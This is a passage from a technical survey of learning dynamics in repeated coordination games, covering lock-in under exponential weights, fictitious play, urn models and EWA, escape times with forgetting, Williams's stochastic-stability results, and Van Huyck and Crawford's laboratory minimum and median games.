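| 2 | 94.2% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 78.2% |
| All later rounds together | 99.5% | 77.8% |

A pair has about a 78% chance of playing the inferior equilibrium, 1-1, from the first round and never leaving it. Some pairs deviate early and come back, which raises the total chance of ending at 1-1 to about 79%. The chance of ending at 6-6 is about 21%.

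With perfect memory, a single deviation can push the other player past one half only in the first four rounds, compared with the first eight or nine under 10% forgetting. Perfect memory also makes the result permanent.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the same product is 0.19. The odds of a deviation then fall ten times as slowly, so most pairs deviate at least once. But each deviation moves the weights much less, and a pair can deviate several times and still finish at 1-1. The product is a lower bound on the chance of permanent inferior play, and it is close to the true value only when players learn fast.

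In Game B, permanent lock-in can protect the better equilibrium. A player who switches from stag to hare while the other keeps hunting stag loses 1, the same loss as for leaving the 1-1 equilibrium in Game A. So if the players start with 10% and 5% chances of hunting hare and η = 1, they hunt stag in every round forever with probability 0.78, the same as in Game A. In adaptive play, rare mistakes would eventually have moved them to hare.

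A good start matters, though. If both players begin equally likely to choose stag or hare, they have only a 9% chance of hunting stag in every round and a 23% chance of hunting hare in every round. Most other pairs mismatch once or twice at first and end up hunting hare.

### Mistakes that never stop

Under exponential weights, the mistakes themselves die out. In noisy fictitious play they continue for ever, and players can still lock in.

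*Learning dynamics in games with stochastic perturbations* (Kaniovski and Young, 1995) studies players who respond to their opponent's past play but have incomplete information about it, face variable payoffs, and sometimes make unexplained errors. In two-by-two games, the process converges with probability one to a point close to a stable Nash equilibrium. By contrast, the adaptive play model that H. Peyton Young published two years earlier never settles permanently.

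Players' records have a fixed length in adaptive play but keep growing in fictitious play, so in fictitious play the gain, the weight on the newest observation, falls as 1/t. If the opponent in Game A has chosen action 2 in all of the first 60 rounds, it takes ten 1s in a row to raise the share of 1s to the threshold of 1/7. After 600 rounds of 2s, it takes 100. In adaptive play with a sample of 28, four mistakes are enough however long the convention has lasted.

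Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, describe which equilibria such players can reach. In their model, random shocks change the payoffs every round. Each player sees their own payoffs for the round and chooses the best reply to the opponent's overall record. With shocks of a particular form, this gives the logit rule. Benaïm and Hirsch look for frequencies that reproduce themselves, meaning that players who respond to them, with the noise included, go on producing the same frequencies. If every action always has some chance of being played, they find that:

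- In two-by-two games, the record converges with probability one to such an equilibrium, provided there are not uncountably many.
- Every stable equilibrium has a positive probability of being the limit, even if another one is more efficient.
- An unstable equilibrium has probability zero (under a smoothness condition).
- Every combination of actions, including the worst, still occurs infinitely often.

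Under logit choice with β = 5, Game A has a stable equilibrium near 1-1, where each player chooses action 1 in about 0.9% of rounds. At least one player makes this slip about once in 54 rounds, however long they play. The pair would tip towards 6-6 only if both players' recorded frequencies rose to nearly 7%. But after 100 rounds, the random effect of all future slips on a player's recorded frequency has a standard deviation of only about one percentage point, and after 10,000 rounds it is a tenth of a point.

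This lock-in occurs only when players are fairly precise. The cutoffs for β/α in EWA apply here to β. The equilibrium near 1-1 disappears below about 4.39 in Game A, and the one near stag disappears below about 3.59 in Game B. So enough constant noise can remove path dependence, but it favours the same equilibria that rare mistakes favour in adaptive play.

*Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) extends part of this to any number of actions. It covers two-player games whose payoffs can be rescaled to be identical for both players, a class that includes Games A and B. In the averaged, deterministic version of noisy fictitious play, behaviour always approaches the set of equilibria, and mixed equilibria are unstable whatever the exact form of the noise. Players therefore generically end up near a pure equilibrium.

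Convergence depends on everyone learning in this way. Kaniovski, Kryazhimskii and Young later find that adding imitators to the population can cause play to cycle in a two-by-two game, even if imitators are arbitrarily rare.

### Urns and competing technologies

The simplest model of this kind of lock-in is the Pólya urn, which has no players. *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm for 2x2 Games* (Posch, 1994) describes an urn that starts with one black ball and one white ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The share of black balls converges with probability one, and its limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

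We can check this by counting. Any sequence of n draws with b black and w white has probability b!w!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order. There are n!/(b!w!) such sequences, so every value of b from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). The early draws matter most because the urn still holds few balls. If eight of the first ten draws are black, black has a 97% chance of ending up with the larger share.

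In the Pólya urn, any share can become permanent. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, adds choice, which leaves only two possible outcomes. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time and choose once. Half the users are of type R and naturally prefer A, and the other half are of type S and naturally prefer B. Each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it:

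| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r × users of A | b_R + r × users of B |
| Type S | a_S + s × users of A | b_S + s × users of B |

While neither technology is far ahead, each user chooses their natural favourite, and A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. Once the lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s, even type S users choose A, and from then on everyone does. Everyone chooses B once B is ahead by more than (a_R − b_R)/r. The lead is therefore a random walk between two absorbing barriers, and it hits one of them with probability one. Arthur calls the process non-ergodic because the order in which people happen to arrive determines the outcome.

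Suppose type R prefers A by 2, type S prefers B by 4, and each new user adds 0.1 to the payoff of the technology they choose. A then takes the whole market if its lead reaches 41, and B does if its lead reaches 21. Until then, the lead follows a fair random walk, so A wins with probability 21/62, or about 34%, even though, for a given number of users, the average user would be better off by 1 if everyone chose B instead of A.

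The odds of each technology winning are sensitive to the mix of adopters who arrive. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* calculates these odds as a gambler's ruin problem. If each technology needs a lead of 10 adopters to win and 55% of arrivals are of type R, the probability that A wins is 88%.

Arthur's users never make mistakes, but permanent lock-in does not depend on this. If a tenth of them choose at random, then beyond A's barrier each new adoption raises A's lead with probability 0.95 and lowers it with probability 0.05, and the chance that the lead ever drops below its current level is 1/19. The market may slip back between the barriers a few times, but it eventually stays outside them for good. Past adoptions never expire, so the lead tends to keep growing, and reversing it takes more and more mistakes.

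The conclusion depends on the benefits continuing to grow. Arthur notes that if the benefits run out at different levels for the two technologies, both may keep a share of the market. With diminishing returns, the barriers push the lead back towards the middle, and the market always ends up evenly split.

### Roth–Erev learning

In Alvin Roth and Ido Erev's reinforcement rule, each player has an urn of balls, and each ball stands for an action. The player draws a ball, plays that action, and adds balls for it equal in number to the payoff received. Players do not need to know the payoff table or see what the other player did.

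Posch studies a version in which each player rescales their urn to hold n balls in round n, and all payoffs are positive. In a two-by-two game with at least one strict equilibrium, the players converge to a pure combination of actions. They can converge to any stable resting point of the expected motion with positive probability, but the probability of converging to an unstable interior one, such as the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game, is zero.

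Posch could not rule out convergence to unstable combinations on the boundary, where both players are certain of their actions but at least one would gain by switching. Some other reinforcement rules do get stuck at such combinations. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size in Strategic-Form Games* (2017) reports that later analysis showed the Erev–Roth urn does not.

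In an example from Posch, a single urn learner chooses between an action that usually yields 10 and occasionally 100, averaging 19, and another that averages 46. Arthur reported that in a very similar model, the learner ends up choosing the better action with probability one. An early run of lucky 100s does no lasting harm, because the learner never stops trying the other action.

In Game A, lone attempts at the better action earn 0 and add no balls, as with δ = 0 in EWA. The urns therefore change only when the players match, and we can calculate the chance that they never match on action 1. Suppose the starting probabilities of action 1 are 0.1 and 0.05 again, and each player's starting weights add up to 1. After k matches on action 2, the probability that the next match is also on action 2 is

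(0.9 + k)(0.95 + k) / [0.005 + (0.9 + k)(0.95 + k)]

Multiplying these together for every k gives 99%. If the starting weights add up to 10, early payoffs have less influence and the figure is 94%. Players who use exponential weights reach 6-6 about 21% of the time from the same start because they can see the 6 they missed.

Even so, both urn players go on trying action 1 for ever, though only about twice between them in the first million rounds. This is because the row player's chance of choosing it after t matches on action 2 is 0.1/(1 + t), and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. The chance that both try it in the same round falls roughly as 1/t², which has a finite sum.

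Deviations can also fade much more slowly. At the stag equilibrium in Game B, a player who hunts hare still earns 3, which adds almost as much to the weight of hare as a successful stag hunt adds to the weight of stag. Once the share of hare hunting is small, it falls roughly as t^(−1/4), so the history must become 16 times as long for the share to halve.

### Vanishing errors and vanishing responses

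These rules lock in for two different reasons. The players may stop making errors, or the errors may stop having much effect:

| Learning rule | Chance of a deviation after t rounds near one equilibrium | Weight of the newest round | What becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | falls exponentially | constant | the actions played |
| Noisy fictitious play | settles at a positive level | falls as 1/t | beliefs |
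| Roth–Erev learning | falls as a power of t | falls as 1/t | choice probabilities |

At the inferior equilibrium of Game A, exponential-weights players eventually seem to an observer never to have considered action 1. Players using noisy fictitious play keep trying it at a steady rate, which the observer could mistake for a sign that the equilibrium is about to change.

Restoring the errors is not enough to undo lock-in. Suppose that players using exponential weights with η = 1 also choose the wrong action by accident 1% of the time, however large the weights are. At the 1-1 equilibrium of Game A, each player's gap in favour of action 2 still rises by an average of 0.93 a round (0.99 from the partner's 2s minus 0.06 from the slips), so a slip that could have changed the outcome in round 3 no longer matters in round 300. Mistakes can keep overturning conventions only if they continue and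 players keep giving them enough weight.

### The odds of each equilibrium

Proofs usually show that an equilibrium has some chance of becoming permanent, but they don't give a formula for that chance. The Pólya urn and Arthur's model are exceptions because a single number describes how far ahead one side is. With two learners, at least two numbers change at once, and each player's next step depends on the other's position.

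D'Andrea and colleagues study f(x, y), the probability of ending at the first equilibrium when the players' current probabilities of choosing its action are x and y. Each of the next round's four possible outcomes moves the players to a new pair of probabilities, and f(x, y) must equal the average of f over those four pairs, weighted by how likely they are. This condition, together with continuity and the values of f at the corners and edges, determines f completely, but D'Andrea and colleagues doubt that an explicit formula can be found.

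They simulate it instead, for a game in which both equilibria pay 1 and both players have a learning rate of 0.1, with 500 runs from each start. If both players begin with a probability of 0.4 for the first action, they settle on it in 18% of runs. If both begin with 0.2, they never do. The sum of the two probabilities is not enough to predict the result. Starts of 0.4 and 0.5 lead to the first equilibrium in about 30% of runs, while starts of 0.1 and 0.8, which have the same sum, lead there in only 14%.

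For fictitious play, Benaïm and Hirsch also call estimating these probabilities "a challenging problem". *Generalized urn schemes and technological dynamics* (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1994) presents urn models of technology adoption in which the initial state affects which long-run outcomes are possible, as well as how likely each one is.

There is also no general estimate of how long lock-in takes. For exponential weights, D'Andrea and colleagues prove that the last deviation comes at some finite time, but they have no bound on that time and do not know whether its average is finite. It is also unknown whether play always converges in larger games where all players receive the same payoff. They have confirmed it only for two players with two actions each.

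## Learning with forgetting: rare escapes and how long they take

If players keep forgetting, no outcome is permanent. The EWA players in the simulation of Game A lose 10% of their old attractions each round, so the process is, strictly speaking, ergodic. Pangallo and colleagues nevertheless call it path-dependent and contrast it with Young's ergodic Markov chains. A pair stuck at the inferior equilibrium will stay there for about a million rounds, so early luck does decide the outcome over shorter stretches of play.

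### Why the starting point stops mattering

In the simulation, a player's gap in favour of action 2 shrinks by 10% each round, then rises by 1 or falls by 6 depending on the partner's action, so it stays between −60 and 10. At a gap of 10, the player chooses action 1 about once in 22,000 rounds, and at −60 they choose action 2 about once in 10^26 rounds. Under exponential weights, where the gap doesn't shrink this way, these probabilities can fall to zero.

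Forgetting also shrinks the differences between histories. Suppose two pairs of players start with different gaps but take the same actions from then on. The difference between their gaps shrinks by 10% each round, so even the largest possible difference, 70, falls to 0.002 after 100 rounds. By then the two pairs have almost identical choice probabilities. If we use the same random numbers to draw both pairs' actions, they will probably never choose differently again. If they do, their gaps can move apart again, but because every action keeps some minimum probability, the pairs eventually reach a point after which they always choose the same actions. Both pairs therefore spend the same long-run share of time at each equilibrium.

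Mathematicians call this kind of process an iterated function system with place-dependent probabilities. Each step applies a randomly chosen map from a set of maps that pull points closer together, with probabilities that depend on the current point. Barnsley, Demko and colleagues (1988) study such systems in *Invariant measures for Markov processes arising from iterated function systems*, and Stenflo surveys the results in *Uniqueness of invariant measures for place-dependent random iterations of functions*.

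One theorem in the survey applies to EWA. In the theorem, a process keeps adding symbols to an infinite record, and that record determines the probability of the next symbol. If every symbol always has a positive probability and the influence of the distant past fades fast enough, there is exactly one long-run distribution, and the process approaches it from any start. In EWA, the symbols are the four possible pairs of actions. Events more than k rounds ago can change a gap by at most 70 × 0.9^k, and a choice probability by at most a quarter of that. These bounds have a finite sum over k, so the influence of the past fades fast enough for the theorem.

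The condition on fading is necessary. Stenflo describes a counterexample by Maury Bramson and Steven Kalikow with two symbols, each of which always has at least a fixed positive probability of coming next. The next symbol depends on averages over longer and longer stretches of the past. Because the influence of the distant past fades too slowly, the process has more than one long-run distribution, even though the "mistakes" never stop.

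The argument for EWA does not depend on δ, the weight on forgone payoffs, because δ changes only what a player adds to the old attractions. It does require α to be above zero, since otherwise old differences never shrink, and β to be finite, since otherwise some actions have no chance of being chosen.

After 100 rounds, the first round has less than 1/30,000 of its original weight in the players' attractions. A lucky start still matters by then only because the players have kept repeating the same actions, and each repetition replaces what they forget.

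### How long the simulated players would stay

We can estimate how long these stays last for the simulated players, who have α = 0.1 and β = δ = κ = 1. At the 1-1 equilibrium, both gaps are close to 10, and one player or the other chooses action 1 about once in 11,000 rounds. This deviation cuts the partner's gap from 10 to 3. Before that gap recovers, the partner has about a 10% chance of choosing action 1 too. Both gaps are then well below 10, and a third deviation has about a 12% chance of following. It usually raises the other player's probability of choosing action 1 above one half, after which the pair nearly always reaches the 6-6 equilibrium.

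Altogether, about one deviation in 80 leads to the better equilibrium, so the average wait is roughly a million rounds. A pair that has settled at 1-1 has about a 0.1% chance of leaving within the next 1,000 rounds. At one round a minute without a break, the average wait would be nearly two years.

Leaving 6-6 is far harder. A player there chooses action 2 with a probability of about e^(−60), and one such choice cuts the partner's gap in favour of action 1 only from 60 to 53. If the partner then sees action 1, the gap starts to recover. The most likely way out is for both players to choose action 2 about 19 times in a row, while their gaps fall from 60 to 53, then 46.7, and eventually zero. These gaps add up to about 415 for each player, so the probability of the run is about e^(−830), and the wait is around 10^360 rounds.

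The same method gives the waits in Game B:

| Move | Approximate average wait, in rounds |
|---|---|
| Game A: from 1-1 to 6-6 | 10^6 |
| Game A: from 6-6 to 1-1 | 10^360 |
| Game B: from stag to hare | 10^10 |
| Game B: from hare to stag | more than 10^140 |

In the long run, the simulated players spend nearly all their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, as in adaptive play. In Game B, a pair of stag hunters therefore eventually ends up at the worse equilibrium, but only after tens of billions of rounds. A single slip at stag cuts the partner's gap only from 10 to 6, so the pair switches only after several more slips close together.

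These waits are very sensitive to the forgetting rate. If the players in Game A forgot 20% a round, their gaps at 1-1 would settle at 5. One of them would deviate about once every 75 rounds, and a single deviation would usually take them to 6-6, so the average wait would be about 80 rounds. If they forgot only 5% a round, the average wait would be more than 10^20 rounds, which would make the inferior equilibrium permanent for practical purposes.

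### Williams's small-gain limit

Williams (2018), in *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play*, analyses these escapes in general. As in noisy fictitious play, random shocks change the players' payoffs each round, and each player picks the best reply to a belief θ about how likely the opponent is to choose each action. After seeing the opponent's action, the player moves θ a fraction ε of the way towards it.

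The gain ε stays constant instead of shrinking, so the weight on old observations decays exponentially. The shocks can follow a normal distribution, which gives probit choice, or a distribution that gives logit choice. With logit choice, the model is EWA with κ = 0 and δ = 1, and ε is the forgetting rate.

The simulated EWA players also fit this model, although they add up payoffs instead of averaging them. Dividing their attractions by 10 turns the totals into weighted averages, and multiplying the choice sensitivity by 10 to compensate keeps every choice probability the same. They are therefore Williams's logit players with a sensitivity of 10 and a gain of 0.1.

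Young makes mistakes increasingly rare, whereas Williams keeps the payoff shocks the same size and lets the gain go to zero. Players then choose unusual actions as often as before, but each one changes beliefs less, so a pair moves from one equilibrium to the other only after a long run of unusual choices.

When the gain is small, beliefs usually drift towards the frequencies that they themselves produce. To escape, the players' actions have to push beliefs against this drift, and Williams measures how unlikely this is with relative entropy. If a player normally chooses an action with probability q, the cost of choosing it in a share p of rounds is

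p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

per round. For example, a player who normally chooses an action 1% of the time might choose it in half of all rounds. This costs about 1.6 a round, so each further round of such behaviour makes the run about five times less likely.

The most likely escape path is the one with the lowest total cost. Beliefs need about 1/ε rounds to move a given distance. If the path's total cost is S when time is measured in units of 1/ε rounds, the average wait grows roughly like e^(S/ε). Halving the gain ε squares this factor. With three or more equilibria, Williams compares the costs using the same kind of rooted trees as Young.

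For symmetric two-by-two games with two stable equilibria, Williams's theorem is that beliefs spend nearly all their time near the risk-dominant one as the gain goes to zero. One step of the printed proof mistakenly turns a power into a product, but a simple comparison supports the conclusion. Beliefs have to travel further to escape the risk-dominant equilibrium than to escape the other one. At every distance from the starting equilibrium, players are also less likely to choose the action that would move beliefs further away, because they lose more payoff by choosing it. Escape from the risk-dominant equilibrium must therefore be rarer when the gain is small.

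Williams's numerical example resembles Game B. Two players who choose the risky action get 4 each, and two who choose the safe action get 3 each. If they mismatch, the safe player gets 2 and the risky player gets 0. The risky action is the better reply only if the opponent chooses it with a probability above 3/5, so the safe action is risk-dominant. These are the escape costs Williams reports:

| Payoff shocks | Leaving the better equilibrium | Leaving the risk-dominant equilibrium |
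|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.28 | 3.71 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 3.17 | 11.68 |
| Logit, sensitivity 10 | 4.52 | 11.66 |

These figures follow only one player's belief. Both players have to produce the unusual run, so the cost for the pair is twice as high. With a gain of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the factor for leaving the better equilibrium is e^(5.6), or about 260. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 10^27. (The theory leaves a multiplying constant undetermined, so these are only rough guides to the number of rounds.)

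Williams also simulated 1,000 pairs with the larger shocks and a gain of 0.1, starting them at the mixed equilibrium. After 100 rounds, about half the pairs were near each equilibrium. After 5,000, nearly all were near the risk-dominant one. In a separate simulation where the gain shrinks over time, two pairs that started at the same point settled at different equilibria.

The quick split in the first 100 rounds is typical of a start at an unstable point. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2011) studies the EWA rule with κ = δ = 1 in a hawk–dove game, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other. The players update only once every N rounds, using average payoffs, so a larger N means less noise. Without forgetting, two players with identical starting probabilities and no noise approach the mixed equilibrium and stay there.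 Any noise makes their probabilities differ, and one player becomes a hawk and the other a dove. The time this takes grows only like the logarithm of N, because learning enlarges a small difference once it appears. To leave a stable equilibrium, noise has to push against learning the whole way, so the wait grows exponentially with N.

### A game where Williams and Young disagree

With three actions, the two kinds of noise can select different equilibria. Williams uses a game from Young's 1993 paper with these payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

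| Own action | Opponent chooses 1 | Opponent chooses 2 | Opponent chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Matching on any action is an equilibrium. Action 3 has the highest matching payoff and is pairwise risk-dominant over each of the other two actions. Adaptive play nevertheless selects action 2.

This is because players at the 8-8 equilibrium can mistakenly choose action 1, which does badly there but makes action 3 look bad as well. If 3/8 of a player's sample is action 1 and the rest is action 3, actions 2 and 3 both have an expected payoff of 5. Mistaken choices of action 2 would have to make up 3/5 of the sample to have the same effect. Moving from action 2 to action 3 takes a 2/5 share of mistakes, slightly more than the 3/8 needed to leave 8-8, so the trees total 1/2 for action 2 and 21/40 for action 3.

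Williams's players almost never leave 8-8 by choosing action 1. Its expected payoff there is close to 0, while action 3's is close to 8, so only an enormous shock would make anyone choose it. They are more likely to leave by choosing action 2, which has a payoff of 5. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the escape cost is 7.4 from 8-8 to 7-7 and 2.4 from 7-7 to 8-8, so 8-8 is the long-run outcome. The 6-6 equilibrium disappears at that level of noise, because action 2's payoff is only 1 lower there and players choose it too often.

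Here, as with the drumming hunters in Game B, the selected equilibrium depends on players mistakenly choosing a bad action as readily as a nearly optimal one. This weakness of uniform mistakes helped the Pareto-optimal equilibrium in Game B but hurts it here.

The waits in two-action games also depend on how strongly the choice rule discourages mistakes that lose a lot of payoff. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, finds the most likely escape paths when two large populations play each other. A mistake that loses a player π has a weight of π under logit choice and π²/2 under probit choice, where a higher weight makes the mistake less likely. In Game B, hare is therefore nine times as hard to leave as stag under logit choice and 27 times as hard under probit choice. In Game A, the better equilibrium is 36 times as hard to leave as the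 other under logit choice and 216 times as hard under probit choice. These ratios apply to the exponent of the wait, so the waits themselves differ by far more.

### Population size and local interaction

According to *The Evolution of Coordination under Inertia* (Norman, 2003), the complaint that the long run takes too long to arrive in large populations goes back to a 1993 paper by Glenn Ellison.

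Suppose 100 players in Game B all play one another, everyone is hunting stag, and each player errs 1% of the time. Moving them to hare takes 25 mistakes in the same round, which happens about once in 10^27 rounds. With 1,000 players it takes about 250 mistakes, and the wait is about 10^260 rounds. Benaïm and Weibull's *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* proves general bounds on how long large populations take to leave a stable state of this kind.

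Ellison's remedy was local interaction, in which the same 100 stag hunters stand in a circle and each plays only the two nearest neighbours. If two neighbours hunt hare by mistake in the same round, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the group of hare hunters grows by one player in each direction every round. Some pair of neighbours makes this mistake about once in 100 rounds, and hare hunting then takes about 50 more rounds to spread around the circle. The wait falls from 10^27 rounds to about 150.

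In a larger circle, the first patch appears sooner because more pairs of neighbours might err. With 1,000 players, a new patch appears about every ten rounds, and several grow at once, so the wait no longer grows exponentially with the number of players. But local interaction speeds up the move to the risk-dominant equilibrium, so it helps players reach 6-6 in Game A and makes them abandon stag sooner in Game B.

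Escape is also faster in small steps than in one large jump. Norman adds a cost of switching actions to the population model, so players keep a slightly worse action rather than switch. This can speed up escape by letting mistakes accumulate. Suppose switching costs 0.5 in the population of 100 stag hunters who all play one another. Once 14 players have moved to hare by mistake, their gain from returning to stag is less than 0.5, so they stay with hare. Further mistakes can then accumulate one at a time until only 62 stag hunters remain, and those players then switch to hare too.

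The hardest step now takes 14 simultaneous mistakes instead of 25. Hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium, is still the long-run outcome, because leaving it takes 63. Norman also considers switching costs that vary randomly and cause the mistakes. In that version, the intermediate steps still help, but switching costs also make the two conventions harder to leave, so inertia shortens the wait only if the average cost is low enough and the population is large enough.

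### Enough noise to remove the trap

The waits above are exponential because learning keeps pulling players back to their current equilibrium. With enough noise, that equilibrium disappears. Gabriel Kreindler and Young have studied the fast selection that results, and Game A shows how it works.

Suppose everyone in a large population starts at action 2 and revises by logit choice with β = 4. A player who expects to meet only action 2 still chooses action 1 about 1.8% of the time. This is below the threshold of 1/7, but it slightly reduces the payoff that the next player to revise would lose by choosing action 1, so that player is a little more likely to choose it. For β below about 4.39, this feedback keeps raising the share of players choosing action 1 until it passes the threshold. At β = 4, half the population is choosing action 1 after about six revisions per player on average, and in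 large populations this number hardly depends on population size.

At β = 5, the feedback stalls at a small share of action 1, and the population needs an unlikely run of mistakes to get past it, so the wait again grows exponentially with the number of players. A modest change in noise therefore turns an easily observed wait into one too long for anyone to observe.

In Game B, enough noise removes the stag equilibrium instead, so fast selection again favours the safer action. For a broader class of games, Pangallo and colleagues cite a 2016 paper in which Itai Arieli and Young establish bounds on how quickly players converge when they switch noisily to better replies.

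### When the long-run prediction is useful

The long-run prediction becomes useful once a group has been learning for several times as long as it takes, on average, to leave its less stable equilibrium. For example, two logit players in Game B who revise one at a time, with β = 3, leave stag after about 40 rounds on average and hare after about 17,000. If they start at stag, the long-run prediction of hare is therefore a good guide after a few hundred rounds, long before they would typically return to stag.

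For the simulated EWA players in Game A, the same test requires several million rounds. Before that, a pair's position after about the first ten rounds is the best predictor of where it will be. The players' starting probabilities matter more than the long-run distribution, even though that distribution eventually describes every pair.

Evidence on how people learn suggests that waits may often be shorter than this. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, note that experimental work has had more success with rules that give recent rounds extra weight than with those that weight all rounds equally. Williams cites estimates by Yin-Wong Cheung and Daniel Friedman that imply fairly large gains. Large gains make escapes more common, but they also take players further from the small-gain limit that Williams's theorem describes, so players can spend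 well under 100% of their long-run time at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

We cannot work out how long to wait from the long-run distribution alone. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) compares logit learning with Metropolis learning. In Metropolis learning, a player considers one randomly chosen action and always switches to it if it pays at least as much as the current one. If it pays less, the player may still switch, with a probability that falls as the loss grows. In potential games, which include Games A and B, both rules have exactly the same long-run distribution.

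Logit and Metropolis learning can follow different paths when players have many actions. Jaleel and Shamma group states into cycles, sets of states in which play circulates before leaving. They show that the time to leave a cycle is of order e^(H/T), where T is the amount of noise and H is a height that depends on the rule. When a set of states forms a cycle under both rules, they find that the height is lower under Metropolis learning. Logit players know what every action would earn, but this does not guarantee that they reach the long-run outcome sooner. Jaleel and Shamma are concerned with engineered systems that have a limited lifetime, where a designer who checks only the long-run distribution may choose a rule that does not reach it within that lifetime.

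## Laboratory groups: first choices and later errors

How long players stay at the worse equilibrium depends on where they start, how quickly they forget and how often they make mistakes. Economists have estimated all three by paying people to play coordination games repeatedly. In some of these games, a group's first choices almost completely determine its last ones. Neither uniform errors nor logit choice describes people's later mistakes very well.

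### The minimum game and the median game

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known experiments in 1990 and 1991. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) describes how they worked. Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7, called an effort, without talking to anyone. The experimenters announced one statistic of the group's efforts, and the same people played again, usually for ten rounds.

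In the minimum game, groups of 14 to 16 people played and the statistic was the lowest effort. Each player's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × lowest effort − 0.10 × own effort

Any effort is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Each player gets $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1.

This game is a stag hunt with more effort levels. Raising your effort by one level gains you 10 cents if everyone else chooses at least the new level, and loses you 10 cents otherwise. It therefore pays only if the chance that everyone else does so is above one half. With a single partner, that partner must be more than 50% likely to choose at least the new level. With 14 others who choose independently, each must be more than 95% likely to do so, well above the 75% required in Game B.

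In the first round, 31% of players chose 7 and only 2% chose 1, but efforts then fell towards 1. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of coordination experiments, lists several later studies that found the same collapse in groups as small as six. When Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil put people in pairs, those who kept the same partner coordinated on the efficient outcome, while the efforts of those who got a new partner each round showed little or no trend.

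For part of the experiment, Van Huyck and his coauthors removed the cost of choosing more than the minimum, and four of six large groups reached the efficient outcome. When the cost returned, efforts collapsed again despite this precedent.

In the median game, nine people played and the payoff was

0.60 + 0.10 × median − 0.05 × (median − own effort)²

The full payoff formula rewarded a high median and penalized players for missing it. A player who missed by one step lost 5 cents, and one who missed by three steps lost 45 cents. Of the two other versions, one replaced the growing penalty with a flat payoff for anyone who missed the median, and the other removed the reward for a high median. All 12 groups across the three versions finished at their first-round median. None of the six groups playing under the full formula reached the efficient equilibrium.

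Devetag and Ortmann warn against attributing the contrast between the two games entirely to the statistic. The penalties in the median game grow quickly and can make a player's payoff negative, which may have pushed first choices towards the middle.

Rare mistakes would produce a similar contrast. Crawford shows that in the minimum game, only the lowest-effort equilibrium is stochastically stable, because one player's low effort is enough to make everyone else lower theirs. In the median game, five of the nine players have to move to change the median in either direction, so in the long run a group spends a positive share of its time at every equilibrium. This is consistent with the results, but we can't use it to predict which median a particular group will keep, because that requires knowing the group's first round.

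### Crawford's account of shrinking disagreement

In Crawford's model, players start with different ideas about what the group will do. Each then adjusts as follows:

new effort = b × last statistic + (1 − b) × own last effort + random shock

Here b, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly players adjust towards the latest result. The shocks are independent across players because people interpret the same result differently. These shocks shrink as the players learn to predict one another.

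Without shocks after the first round, the statistic would never change. Suppose five players choose 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and b is 0.5. In a median game they move to 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, and the median is still 5. In a minimum game they move to 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, and the minimum is still 3. The player who sets the statistic keeps the same choice, and the others move toward it without overshooting.

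In the experiment, however, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 cases where it was not already at its lowest possible value, so some players must have chosen below the previous minimum. The shocks allow this, and their effect depends on whether the statistic is the minimum or the median. The lowest of 15 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.74 standard deviations below the mean, so disagreement keeps lowering the minimum. Disagreement moves the median up as often as down, because the median of the draws is on average at the mean.

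Crawford adds up these effects over the whole session. In the large minimum groups, the estimated average starting effort is 5.45 and b is 0.25, so the expected final effort is approximately

5.45 − 0.25 × 1.74 × S

where S is the spread of the players' beliefs, measured in standard deviations and summed over the rounds. Crawford thinks S is very unlikely to be below 10, which puts the final effort at 1.1 or less. In the median games there is no drift, and the expected final effort is the same as the average starting effort, which Crawford estimates at 4.7 to 6.3 depending on the version.

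Players in this model settle permanently at one equilibrium with probability one if the variances of the shocks have a finite sum. The two-state chain with fading noise stopped switching for a similar reason. Crawford's estimates meet the finite-sum condition in every treatment but one. In Young's model, by contrast, the noise never fades.

In Crawford's model, each later shock also has a permanent effect, so early luck only partly determines the outcome. Crawford estimates that the first median accounts for 46% of the variance in final medians in the version of the median game with the full payoff formula. The figure is 58% in the version without a reward for a high median and 81% in the version with a flat payoff for missing the median. The perfect record of 12 groups out of 12 therefore probably overstates how firmly the first round fixes the outcome. If each group had a one-in-five chance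 of leaving its first median, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the 12 did.

### The continental divide game

In *Adaptive Behavior and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997) designed a game to test whether groups separate at the point that fictitious play predicts. In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong call it the continental divide game because two groups that start close together can end up far apart.

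In each of 15 rounds, seven people each choose a number from 1 to 14, and their payoffs depend on their own number and the group's median. In one of the game's two equilibria everyone chooses 3 and earns 60 cents a round, and in the other everyone chooses 12 and earns $1.12.

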